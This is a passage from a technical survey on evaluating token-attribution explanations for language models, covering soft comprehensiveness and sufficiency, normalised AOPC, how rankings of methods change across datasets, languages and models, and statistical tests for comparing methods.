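Ordering each pair at random would give a diagnosticity of 0.5. Three of the four averages are below that, whereas Chan and colleagues reported about 0.77 for comprehensiveness and 0.74 for sufficiency on BERT.

One likely reason is ties, which count as failures. Comprehensiveness treats a rise in confidence as zero, so two explanations tie at zero whenever neither set of removals makes the model less confident. Zhao and Aletras don't report how often this happened. If a quarter of the comparisons were ties, breaking them at random would raise 0.394 to about 0.52 without making the metric any better at recognising faithful explanations. Soft scores vary more finely and should tie less often, so some of the reported gain could come from having fewer ties.

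Random scores can also get a higher ordinary comprehensiveness than an attribution method. In one biomedical abstract about the drug aliskiren, DeepLIFT's top tokens included many repetitions of "aliskiren", "from" and "in", while random scores selected a more varied set of words. Comprehensiveness was 0.853 for the random scores and 0.813 for DeepLIFT. Such a result could mean that the metric is wrong or that the attribution method did no better than chance on that text. The attribution methods also differed from those that Chan and colleagues used, which included LIME and word omission.

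### How much of the text each method keeps

Soft perturbation has no explicit cut-off, so the average importance score determines how much of the text is removed. When the researcher keeps important tokens, a method whose scores average 0.5 retains about half of the embedding content, while one whose scores average 0.1 retains only about a tenth. Huang and Chan point out that the first method can score higher on sufficiency simply because the model receives more of the text. It can also score higher on comprehensiveness, because its larger scores remove more of the text.

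Scores from different methods often have very different averages. Zhao and Shan's ReAGent gives scores that sum to 1 over the whole text. Without rescaling, these scores would keep about one token's worth of content in a 36-token text, while random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would keep about 18 tokens' worth.

Huang and Chan measured the effect for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews. Their versions of the metrics follow Zhao and Shan, who adapted soft perturbation to models that generate text. These versions use the Hellinger distance between the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the perturbation, instead of the drop in one probability. The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Among the attribution methods in the table, Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own and combines gradients with attention,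 and value zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
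| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores rank second on sufficiency, ahead of every established method. They contain no information about the model, so their high rank must come from the amount of text they keep. The pattern is weaker for comprehensiveness, where random scores rank in the lower half.

### Equalising the amount kept

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score from a method to the same power, α, chosen so that the new scores have a target average, π:

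(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

Here m is the number of tokens. A power above 1 lowers the average and a power below 1 raises it, but neither changes the order of the tokens. For example, two methods could rank the words of "A quietly brilliant film" identically.

| | A | quietly | brilliant | film | Average | Expected tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
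| Method 2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.315 | 1.26 |
| Method 2 after correction to π = 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Method 1 already meets the target of 0.50, so its α is 1. Method 2 needs α = 0.5, which replaces each score with its square root and gives the same scores as Method 1. Before the correction, Method 1 would probably have scored better on sufficiency because it kept 0.74 more tokens on average. After the correction, the two methods have the same expected score. If Method 2 had given 0.81 to "A" and 0.04 to "brilliant", the correction would still equalise the average number of tokens kept, but the methods would keep different words and could score differently.

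The right power is rarely such a simple number, so software finds it by trial and error for each text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The correction can't reach every target for every method, because a score of zero stays zero under any positive power. If 30 percent of a method's scores are zero, the correction can keep at most 70 percent of the text.

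On the IMDb reviews, the correction changed the ranking substantially. Random scores fell from second place to last on sufficiency. Attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two, and Grad-ELLM lost the lead. Huang and Chan give uncorrected scores only for Llama on this dataset, so the same comparison can't be made for Mistral-7B.

They do give corrected scores for both models, averaged over five datasets. On sufficiency, DeepLIFT led on one model, while input times gradient and saliency tied for the lead on the other. Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine on both, counting random scores as one of the nine. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM came first and DeepLIFT second on both models, but by only 0.032 and 0.003.

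The larger margin depends on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, where several methods scored above 2. Scores can be this high because a partly erased text can shift the output more than an empty one. On the other four datasets for that model, value zeroing averages 0.568 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. Huang and Chan also tried several layer counts for Grad-ELLM on each dataset and model, and kept the one that scored best on these same metrics. They ran most of the other methods with default settings, so the comparison favours Grad-ELLM.

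Like AOPC, the area under the curve averages over amounts of text and can hide the same kind of reversal. In the curves for Llama on SST-2, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when π was between about 0.50 and 0.65. Huang and Chan aren't sure why. The model may need surrounding words to do the task, or the methods may put their top tokens in the wrong order.

### HETA and the uncorrected metrics

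The flaw matters for recent claims based on the original soft metrics. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method has the highest soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency for every model and dataset tested. For GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on a dataset of related word pairs separated by distracting text, HETA scores 10.3 on comprehensiveness and the best of nine other methods scores 2.05. The corresponding sufficiency scores are 2.31 and 0.50.

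To judge the ranking, a reader needs each method's average score after scaling to between 0 and 1. If HETA's average was much higher, it kept more text in the sufficiency test and removed more in the comprehensiveness test, which could raise both results. Grad-ELLM led on both metrics in the IMDb test before the correction and lost its sufficiency lead afterwards. But a method that identified the important tokens better could also lead on both, and HETA's lead might survive the correction or even grow. Rerunning the comparison with the same π for every method would show whether HETA still leads.

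The scale of the results is also unclear. Pramanik and colleagues report values as low as −1.48, but neither soft metric can be negative under Zhao and Shan's formulas. Zhao and Shan divide each score by the score for random importance values and publish the logarithm, which can be negative. If HETA's results are natural logarithms of this kind, 10.3 means about 30,000 times the random score. A ratio that large may be due more to a random score near zero than to HETA, so a reader would need the raw scores too.

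The scores for the competing methods also contain discrepancies. Pramanik and colleagues give ReAGent a comprehensiveness of 1.68 for GPT-J on the word-pair data, while Zhao and Shan report 5.48 for the same model and dataset. Different settings or samples might explain this. It is harder to explain why five rows of Pramanik and colleagues' GPT-J results match rows in Zhao and Shan's table of averages over six models, to within 0.01 in all six columns. In four of the five matches, the two rows are for different attribution methods. For example, the ContextCite figures match Zhao and Shan's for input times gradient. The cause is unclear, and the matches do not affect HETA's own scores, but someone would have to rerun the competing methods to know how large HETA's lead is.

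HETA also resembles the test. Both measure how far the model's output shifts when token content is removed, HETA by masking each token for part of its score and the soft metrics by erasing token content. This similarity probably isn't the main reason for HETA's lead. When Pramanik and colleagues used only that part of the score, average comprehensiveness for GPT-J fell from 9.78 to 2.23, lower than with either of the other two parts alone.

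Pramanik and colleagues support the claim with a second test that doesn't perturb the input. It joins an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question, then subtracts the importance a method assigns to the story from the importance it assigns to the answer's evidence. HETA again scores highest. Because the importance scores for each text sum to 1, the result should never exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.80 for GPT-J, so the published numbers must be on another scale. Pramanik and colleagues also evaluate with classical perturbation metrics. Metrics that use only the ranking of tokens avoid the retained-text problem, but a reader would still need to check their results at more than one cut-off.

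## Comparing scores across datasets and models

A published comparison covers a few datasets and models, but most readers want to know about others. They may ask whether the attribution method that scored best would also score best on their own data. They may also want to claim that one classifier's explanations are more faithful than another's. That claim needs stronger support than a ranking of methods does, because the two models' scores have to be on the same scale.

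### Whether the winner stays the same on another dataset

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran their rewriting test on three datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews) and AG-News (news articles that the model sorts into four topics). The table gives the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over the three editors, for both versions of Gemma-2b. Lower is better, and a text whose prediction never changes counts as 50 percent.

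| Method | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 |
| Erasure | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 |
| Gradient times input | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
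| Random | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 |

For the instruction-tuned model, erasure did best on SST-2 and gradient times input on IMDB. The top three rows are in opposite orders on the two datasets. On AG-News, random scores did better than every method with two of the three editors.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. Each result comes from 200 texts, and erasure leads gradient norm on SST-2 by only 0.1 points and trails it with one of the editors. Gradient times input has a more reliable lead on IMDB, where it won with all three editors by 0.9 to 1.4 points. On AG-News the averages are close to the cap of 50, so most predictions probably never changed and the test was unlikely to separate the methods.

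For the fine-tuned model, the gaps between the methods' scores are much wider on both review datasets, and the top three methods keep the same order. A ranking may therefore be more likely to hold across datasets when the scores are far apart.

Basu and Chakraborty found a sharper reversal for BERT. Ranked from most to least faithful, the methods were LIME, integrated gradients, attention and gradient on SST-2, but gradient, attention, LIME and integrated gradients on IMDB. Only one of the six pairs kept its order, so Kendall's tau is −0.67. They also tested whether each explanation beat random token sets of the same size by more than chance. On SST-2, LIME passed this test for 11 percent of texts and the other three methods for none, so the order of those three means little. On IMDB, gradient passed for 57 percent and attention for 33 percent, while LIME and integrated gradients never passed.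 LIME may have ranked lower on IMDB partly because it has to estimate far more coefficients for a long review.

A larger comparison had similar results. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on six decoder-only models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its datasets include Known, which has short factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", and WikiBio, in which the model continues an encyclopedia entry. Averaged over the six models, the rankings of the methods on these two datasets have a tau of 0.47.

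Most of that agreement comes from the top and bottom of the rankings. Noiser, the researchers' own method, ranks first on both datasets, and two attention methods take the last two places. Among the other seven methods, tau is −0.05, which means almost no agreement. Sequential integrated gradients, for example, ranks eighth of ten on Known and third on WikiBio. Rankings also vary by model. On Known, Gradient SHAP ranks second for the smallest model and eighth for Llama3-8B.

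These results use the soft metrics without Huang and Chan's correction, so some of the changes may reflect how much text each method keeps. A third dataset is harder to use because its published scores for the two Gemma models are identical for eight of the ten methods.

### Separating the text from the model

A new dataset often comes with a new model trained on it, so either could cause a change in the ranking. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) separated the two by fine-tuning BERT on each of six review datasets, then testing each model on its own kind of text and on two others. They compared five attribution methods on versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that divide by the drop in confidence for an empty input.

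Scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, scored highest on both metrics in all 18 combinations of model and test set. The order of the other methods was less stable. The table gives plain attention's comprehensiveness minus DeepLIFT's, so a negative value means DeepLIFT scored higher.

| Model trained on | Tested on SST sentences | Tested on IMDB | Tested on Yelp |
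|---|---|---|---|
| SST | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| IMDB | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Yelp | −0.03 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

For SST and IMDB, the order of the explanation methods depended mostly on the text. DeepLIFT led on the short SST sentences and attention led on the long IMDB reviews, whichever data the model was trained on. For Amazon product reviews, the order depended on the model's training data instead. Attention led by 0.16 or 0.17 on all three product types when the model was trained on pantry goods, but DeepLIFT led by 0.02 or 0.03 on all three when it was trained on musical instruments. A developer would therefore need to repeat the comparison after retraining a model or applying it to a new kind of text.

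Raw scores can also give a false impression of how faithful explanations are on unfamiliar data. For the model trained on Yelp, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The random baseline rose just as much, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLIFT's margin over it stayed at 0.04. DeepLIFT scored higher on SST and IMDB because the model was more sensitive there to masking of any kind. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend judging a method by how far it exceeds the random baseline. Some methods fail that test. With the model trained on musical instruments, DeepLIFT scored 0.25 on pantry reviews and attention scored 0.22, both below the random baseline of 0.27.

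### Languages and prompts

Comparisons between languages usually also compare texts with different content. Basu and Chakraborty found that, for GPT-2, attention's win rate against random token sets was 52.4 percent on German but only 15.8 percent on French. But the German texts were customer feedback from social media, and the French texts were film reviews. To hold the content constant, they machine-translated 200 SST-2 sentences into both languages.

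| GPT-2, attention | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written in the language | 52.4% | 15.8% |
| Translated SST-2 sentences | 34.1% | 37.6% |

The German score fell by 18 points and the French score rose by 22, which reversed the order of the languages. Basu and Chakraborty therefore decline to rank languages and attribute the results to the combination of model, language, dataset and replacement rule. The 15.8 percent for French conflicts with the 49.0 percent from their test of different cut-offs. If 49.0 percent is right, the two languages started almost level. The fall for German does not depend on which French figure is right, although awkward machine translation might account for some of the change.

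Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, argue that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs. They therefore scored how important each word was to a multilingual model's predictions for an English text and for its translation, matched the words, and correlated the scores. The average correlation was 0.36 to 0.41 for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, but only 0.14 to 0.27 for Thai, Swahili and Urdu.

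These scores correlated strongly with the models' accuracy in each language (0.83 over the seven languages). A low score for Thai may therefore mean that the model understands Thai poorly or that the software matched the words badly, rather than that the attribution methods fail. The test also measures consistency more than faithfulness, because a method that always gave nouns high scores could do well whatever the model relied on.

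Scores for instruction-following models also vary with the wording of the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty tried several prompts for GPT-2 on SST-2. Attention's win rate was 10.7 points above gradient's with their standard prompt and 11.8 points below it with a minimal one. GPT-2 could barely do the task with these prompts. Its accuracy was 52 and 59 percent, and guessing would give about 50. The ranking might vary less with a stronger model.

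Some rankings of explanation methods do hold across many settings. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted tokens, attention beat gradient for all seven models on SST-2 and for all but one on each of their other three English datasets. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces an add-on for existing attribution methods that traces importance through the words a model has already generated. The add-on improved the score in all 40 tests, by 11 percent on average, across five base methods, two datasets, two models and two metrics. The tests are not independent, since they reuse the same texts and models. They are also narrower than most comparisons, because each compares a method with a modified version of itself.

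### Why two models' scores are on different scales

Edin and colleagues show that two models can get different AOPC scores even when the explanations of both are exactly right. They compare the linear model from earlier, whose weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, with another linear model whose weights are 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0 when every input equals 1. The table shows the comprehensiveness calculation for each model, with its weights as the explanation.

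| Inputs removed | Drop, first model | Drop, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs, which makes its output fall sooner. It also has the better sufficiency score, at 0.35 against 0.50 (lower is better). Someone might prefer a model that relies on few inputs, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure this separately from faithfulness.

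The AOPC an explanation can get also depends on how the model combines its inputs. In Edin and colleagues' toy model of redundant inputs, either input in a pair is enough to add that pair's 0.7 or 0.3 to the output. Another toy model requires both inputs in each pair. The researchers tried every order of removal to find the lowest and highest possible AOPC.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
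|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either input in a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both inputs in a pair are needed | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst explanation of the last model scores 0.65, higher than the best explanation of the model above it. The highest possible value is the best comprehensiveness score, and the lowest is the best sufficiency score, because sufficiency removes the tokens in reverse order.

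The upper limit of AOPC also differs between real classifiers. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 tokens, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models, including those by Hase and colleagues and by Chrysostomou and Aletras.

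Dividing by the drop for an empty input, as Chrysostomou and Aletras do, doesn't solve the problem. The output of both linear models drops by 1.0 when every input is removed, so their scores would remain 0.75 and 0.90.

### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

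The correct attributions now get a comprehensiveness of 1 for both linear models, since (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.25 = 1 and (0.90 − 0.35) / 0.55 = 1. The best possible sufficiency is 0.

Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose an attribution method swaps the two most important inputs in each linear model. AOPC falls to 0.725 for the first model and 0.775 for the second, so the second still looks better explained. The normalised scores are 0.90 and 0.77, which rank the first model higher. This ranking is more sensible because the swapped weights differ by only 0.1 in the first model but by 0.5 in the second.

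Finding the limits is difficult because an exhaustive search tries every order of removal, and 12 tokens have about 479 million orders. Removing the same tokens in a different order leaves the same text, so storing results would cut the work to 4,096 model runs, but that number doubles with every extra token.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one token at a time. At each step, it extends every order in a shortlist by each remaining token, then keeps the best few. The search runs once for the upper limit and once for the lower. With a shortlist of B orders and a text of N tokens, this takes about BN² model runs, compared with N for plain AOPC. A 100-token text with a shortlist of five needs about 50,000 runs, which took roughly a minute for BERT on one data-centre GPU. Texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. The limits don't depend on the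 attribution method, so the same limits for a text can be used for every method.

A shortlist of five was enough for most datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some AG-News tokens matter only when removed together. The toy model in which either input of a pair is enough shows how this could cause errors in the search. Removing any single input changes nothing, so a search that keeps only one order picks the first removal arbitrarily. If it removes the third input, removing the fourth then causes the largest drop, and the search ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. The best explanation would then get a normalised score of about 3.7. To avoid such errors, Edin and colleagues recommend doubling the shortlist until the limits stop changing.

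### What normalisation changes

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods and twelve models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. For each dataset, they computed Kendall's tau between the model rankings before and after normalisation, and did the same for the rankings of attribution methods.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
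|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalising comprehensiveness scores changes the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods. Tau between the original and normalised rankings ranges from 0.25 to 0.93 for models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods. Sufficiency shows a similar contrast except on SNLI, where the ranking of models did not change. Normalisation therefore matters mainly for comparing models or judging whether a single score is high. Edin and colleagues consider it unnecessary for ranking methods on one model and one dataset, but they caution that they tested too few models, tasks and datasets to rule out exceptions.

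Normalisation cannot reverse the order of two methods on a single text, but it can do so when scores are averaged over several texts. Suppose the lower and upper limits are 0.1 and 0.3 for one text and 0.2 and 0.9 for another. Method A scores 0.28 and 0.60, and method B scores 0.20 and 0.72. B has the higher raw average, 0.46 against 0.44, but A has the higher normalised average, 0.74 against 0.62. Raw AOPC gives more weight to texts on which the model's output can change more, whereas normalised AOPC puts every text on the same scale. Neither weighting is obviously correct, so even a comparison on one model can depend on this choice when two methods are close.

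Large differences between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may fit the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that tokens contribute independently. Mask tokens may also affect the two models differently. The limits used for normalisation come from masked texts too, so normalisation does not make those texts more similar to the ones the model was trained on.

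### Similar classifiers with very different scores

Edin and colleagues suspect that decision-flip metrics have the same weakness, because a model that relies on few tokens will change its prediction sooner. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) had already found large differences with such a metric. They ranked tokens by integrated gradients and replaced them with the unknown token. Their fidelity score is 100 percent minus the average share of tokens they had to replace to change the label, and a text whose label never changes scores zero.

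One study compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, using about 200 texts for each pairing of model and dataset. F1 is a measure of accuracy that here gives each class equal weight.

| | SST-2 | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT (%) | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
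| Fidelity, RoBERTa (%) | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Label never changed, BERT (%) | 35.0 | 9.0 | 88.0 | 5.5 |
| Label never changed, RoBERTa (%) | 35.5 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 14.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate at classifying the Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91 percent of these comments are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa kept its original label on 86 percent of the texts however many tokens the researchers replaced, while BERT did so on 9 percent. Crothers and colleagues point out that RoBERTa's low score arguably reflects a strength, since the model resists meaningless changes to its input.

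The gap between the overall scores comes entirely from texts whose label didn't change, which score zero. RoBERTa's average on the 14 percent that did change must be about 84 percent, while BERT's average on its 91 percent is about 33 percent. On texts where the label changed, RoBERTa's explanations therefore found the decisive tokens much sooner. Those texts may differ between the two models, so this doesn't show that RoBERTa's explanations are better, but it does show that the overall score reveals little about them.

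An explanation can score zero even when it picks the right words. In the film-review excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words", integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing those three lowered the model's confidence in "positive" from 99 to 72 percent. Replacing two more, which left only "words", raised it to 95 percent, and the label never changed.

Crothers and colleagues attribute such behaviour to inputs unlike the training texts. They averaged the models' internal representations of each dataset and found that these averages moved steadily away from their original position as they masked more tokens. In a two-dimensional map of the representations, masking two tokens moved SST-2 texts, which average 12 tokens, well outside the region that ordinary texts occupy. Such maps can distort distances, and the researchers inferred the link to erratic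 predictions without testing it directly. The result fits the earlier evidence that models respond unpredictably to damaged text.

Further training can change the scores as much as switching architecture. Crothers and colleagues trained the classifiers on texts that attack programs had altered to fool them, then remeasured fidelity on ordinary texts. For BERT on Civil Comments, fidelity rose from 10.3 percent to between 32.1 and 80.5 percent, depending on the attack program. On SST-2 it stayed between 45.4 and 49.9 percent, close to the original 49.1. These results contradict an earlier suggestion that such training generally makes models easier to interpret.

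Crothers and colleagues propose calling what these metrics measure "sensitivity to iterative masking". They consider the metrics useful for comparing explanations of the same model, but advise against using them to decide which of two models is more interpretable. Normalised AOPC removes one obstacle to comparing models, but it would work poorly for a model whose confidence barely changes under masking, like the RoBERTa classifier for Wikipedia comments. The upper and lower limits for such a model nearly coincide, and dividing by the small gap between them magnifies any noise in the score.

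## Running a comparison and deciding which orderings to report

A comparison of attribution methods produces one ranking for each condition, meaning each combination of metric, replacement rule, cut-off, dataset and model. When the rankings conflict, a researcher can still report the pairs of methods that keep the same order throughout. Finding those pairs takes nine steps:

1. State what the explanation should show, such as which words the prediction depends on.
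2. Choose metrics that test that claim.
3. Choose at least two replacement rules that disturb the text in different ways.
4. Fix the cut-off in advance, or report results at several.
5. Choose several datasets, and several random seeds for any method that involves sampling.
6. Add random importance scores as an extra method.
7. Score every method on every text under every condition.
8. For each pair of methods, count the conditions in which each one wins and measure the margins.
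9. Report only the orderings that hold.

### Setting up the conditions

If a lender states in a refusal notice that the decision depended on the four factors listed, comprehensiveness with a cut-off of four tests that claim, but sufficiency does not. If the two metrics rank methods differently, the researcher should report a separate ranking for each claim. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use should also justify the choice of altered inputs and how the results are combined.

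Two methods can disagree simply because they explain different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes some checks to make before treating a disagreement as real. The researcher confirms that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units (such as whole words or pieces of words), then compares what each method treats as an absent word. Methods that rely on sampling also need to be rerun with more samples to see how much their scores change.

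The replacement rules should have different side effects, as deletion and filler words do. Masking and padding are more alike, so agreement between them adds less evidence. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that none of the common rules they tested on image classifiers removed information without also making the images unfamiliar, which is a reason to use several imperfect rules. They also suggest a quick check that an input made up entirely of replacement values does not lead the model to favour any class. Most of the rules they tried failed it. For text, a researcher could run the classifier on a review that consists only of mask tokens.

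The researcher should list the conditions before seeing any results, then report every condition. Otherwise, the choice of settings can determine which method wins, as Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They took 18 settings based on common practice for image classifiers, combining three types of replacement value, three step sizes for removing pixels, and a choice of whether to rescale the importance scores. They then searched for the setting that most favoured each of three attribution methods, and on chest X-rays they could make any of the three win. A researcher who tries a few settings and publishes only the clearest result can introduce the same bias by accident.

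Methods that rely on sampling, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, can give different scores when the random seed changes. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes 50 runs of two Shapley methods on 30 inputs from each of five tabular datasets. For more than a quarter of the inputs, the tests could not confirm which feature ranked first at the 5 percent significance level.

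One kind of random baseline may not be enough. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared nine real methods with three uninformative ones in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. For text, a useful second baseline would rank words by position. Basu and Chakraborty give examples in which gradient attribution for Llama 3.1-8B ranks an opening "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous", a pattern this baseline would help to detect.

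It also helps to know the best score an explanation can get on each metric. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use beam search to find explanations that directly optimise metrics such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The resulting scores are a good reference point, but ranking the search against other methods would be unfair because it optimises the metric itself. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) likewise objects to judging an attribution method by a robustness metric that the method was built to optimise.

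Running every condition is practical for models of moderate size. Four methods, 400 texts, five cut-offs, two replacement rules, two metrics and three datasets require 96,000 model runs, plus the computation for the attributions. Basu and Chakraborty report about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card for 500 texts with 50 random token sets each, or at least 25,000 runs. At that rate, the 96,000 runs would take about an hour.

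### Testing the difference between two methods

On some texts every method scores high because one word determines the label, and on others every method scores low. This variation can hide a small but consistent difference between two methods. The researcher should therefore subtract one method's score from the other's on each text and analyse the differences.

Suppose methods A and B average 0.45 and 0.42 in comprehensiveness on the same 400 reviews. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. Treating them as unrelated gives a 95 percent interval of −0.005 to 0.065 for A's lead, which includes zero. Using the paired differences, which have a standard deviation of 0.16, narrows the interval to between 0.015 and 0.045.

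A bootstrap produces such an interval without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. The researcher draws 400 reviews at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of these averages. This requires no new model runs. Basu and Chakraborty use only 200 repetitions, which leaves about five averages beyond each end, so the ends of their intervals are rough.

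A paired significance test gives a p-value, the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if neither method had an advantage. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) first tests whether each of 14 methods scores significantly better than random, then studies how consistently each metric ranks them. With enough texts, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so the size of the difference needs reporting too.

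These intervals account only for uncertainty from which texts were sampled for the test set. Basu and Chakraborty's interval for GPT-2's attention win rate on French runs from 11.2 to 20.4 percent, far below the conflicting 49.0 percent from their test of cut-offs. Some difference in set-up, or a mistake, changed the result much more than a new sample of texts would.

Many comparisons also produce some false findings. Four methods form six pairs, so six conditions require 36 tests. If all the methods were equally good, about two of the 36 would still reach the 5 percent level by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those that a researcher reports. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

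p(i) ≤ (i / m) × 0.05

The researcher then accepts the results with the i smallest p-values. Suppose the six pairs in one condition have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.041, 0.045 and 0.60. Five are below 0.05, but the limits are 0.008, 0.017, 0.025, 0.033, 0.042 and 0.050, so only the first three are accepted. The correction can remove many results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies importance scores for a language model's internal features, reports that six of 15 faithfulness tests remained significant after correction.

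Adding conditions makes a false claim less likely when the claim is that one method beats another in all of them, because every test must succeed. A simple approach is to take the largest p-value across conditions for each pair of methods, then correct for multiple comparisons across the pairs. This standard is strict, because six independent tests that each have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference would all succeed only 26 percent of the time. A researcher could instead require the same winner in every condition and a clear margin in most, as long as they set that rule before seeing the results.

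### Which orderings hold across conditions

In an invented example, six conditions rank methods A to D, from most to least faithful, as ABCD, BACD, ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BCAD. Kendall's tau, averaged over every pair of conditions, is 0.58, which looks like reasonable agreement. But A and B each rank above the other in three conditions, and an author who had run only the first condition would name A as the best method.

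| Pair | Conditions in which the first method beats the second |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 of 6 |
| A and C | 5 of 6 |
| A and D | 6 of 6 |
| B and C | 6 of 6 |
| B and D | 6 of 6 |
| C and D | 5 of 6 |

The results support ranking D below both A and B, and C below B. They do not show that A is best, because B beats it half the time.

Five wins out of six is weak evidence. If the order of two methods were a coin toss in each condition, one of them would win at least five times 22 percent of the time, and all six times 3 percent of the time. Real conditions often share texts and a model, which makes their results less independent than coin tosses, so even six wins out of six is weaker evidence than it would be if the conditions were independent.

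An average tau cannot show which methods changed places. Suppose the six rankings were instead ABCD, ABDC, ABCD, ABDC, BACD and ADBC. The average would still be 0.58, but A would come first in five of the six conditions, and the even split would be between C and D. The average also depends on which methods are included. If the original example had a fifth method that always came last, the average would rise to 0.75, even though the other four would be ranked exactly as before.

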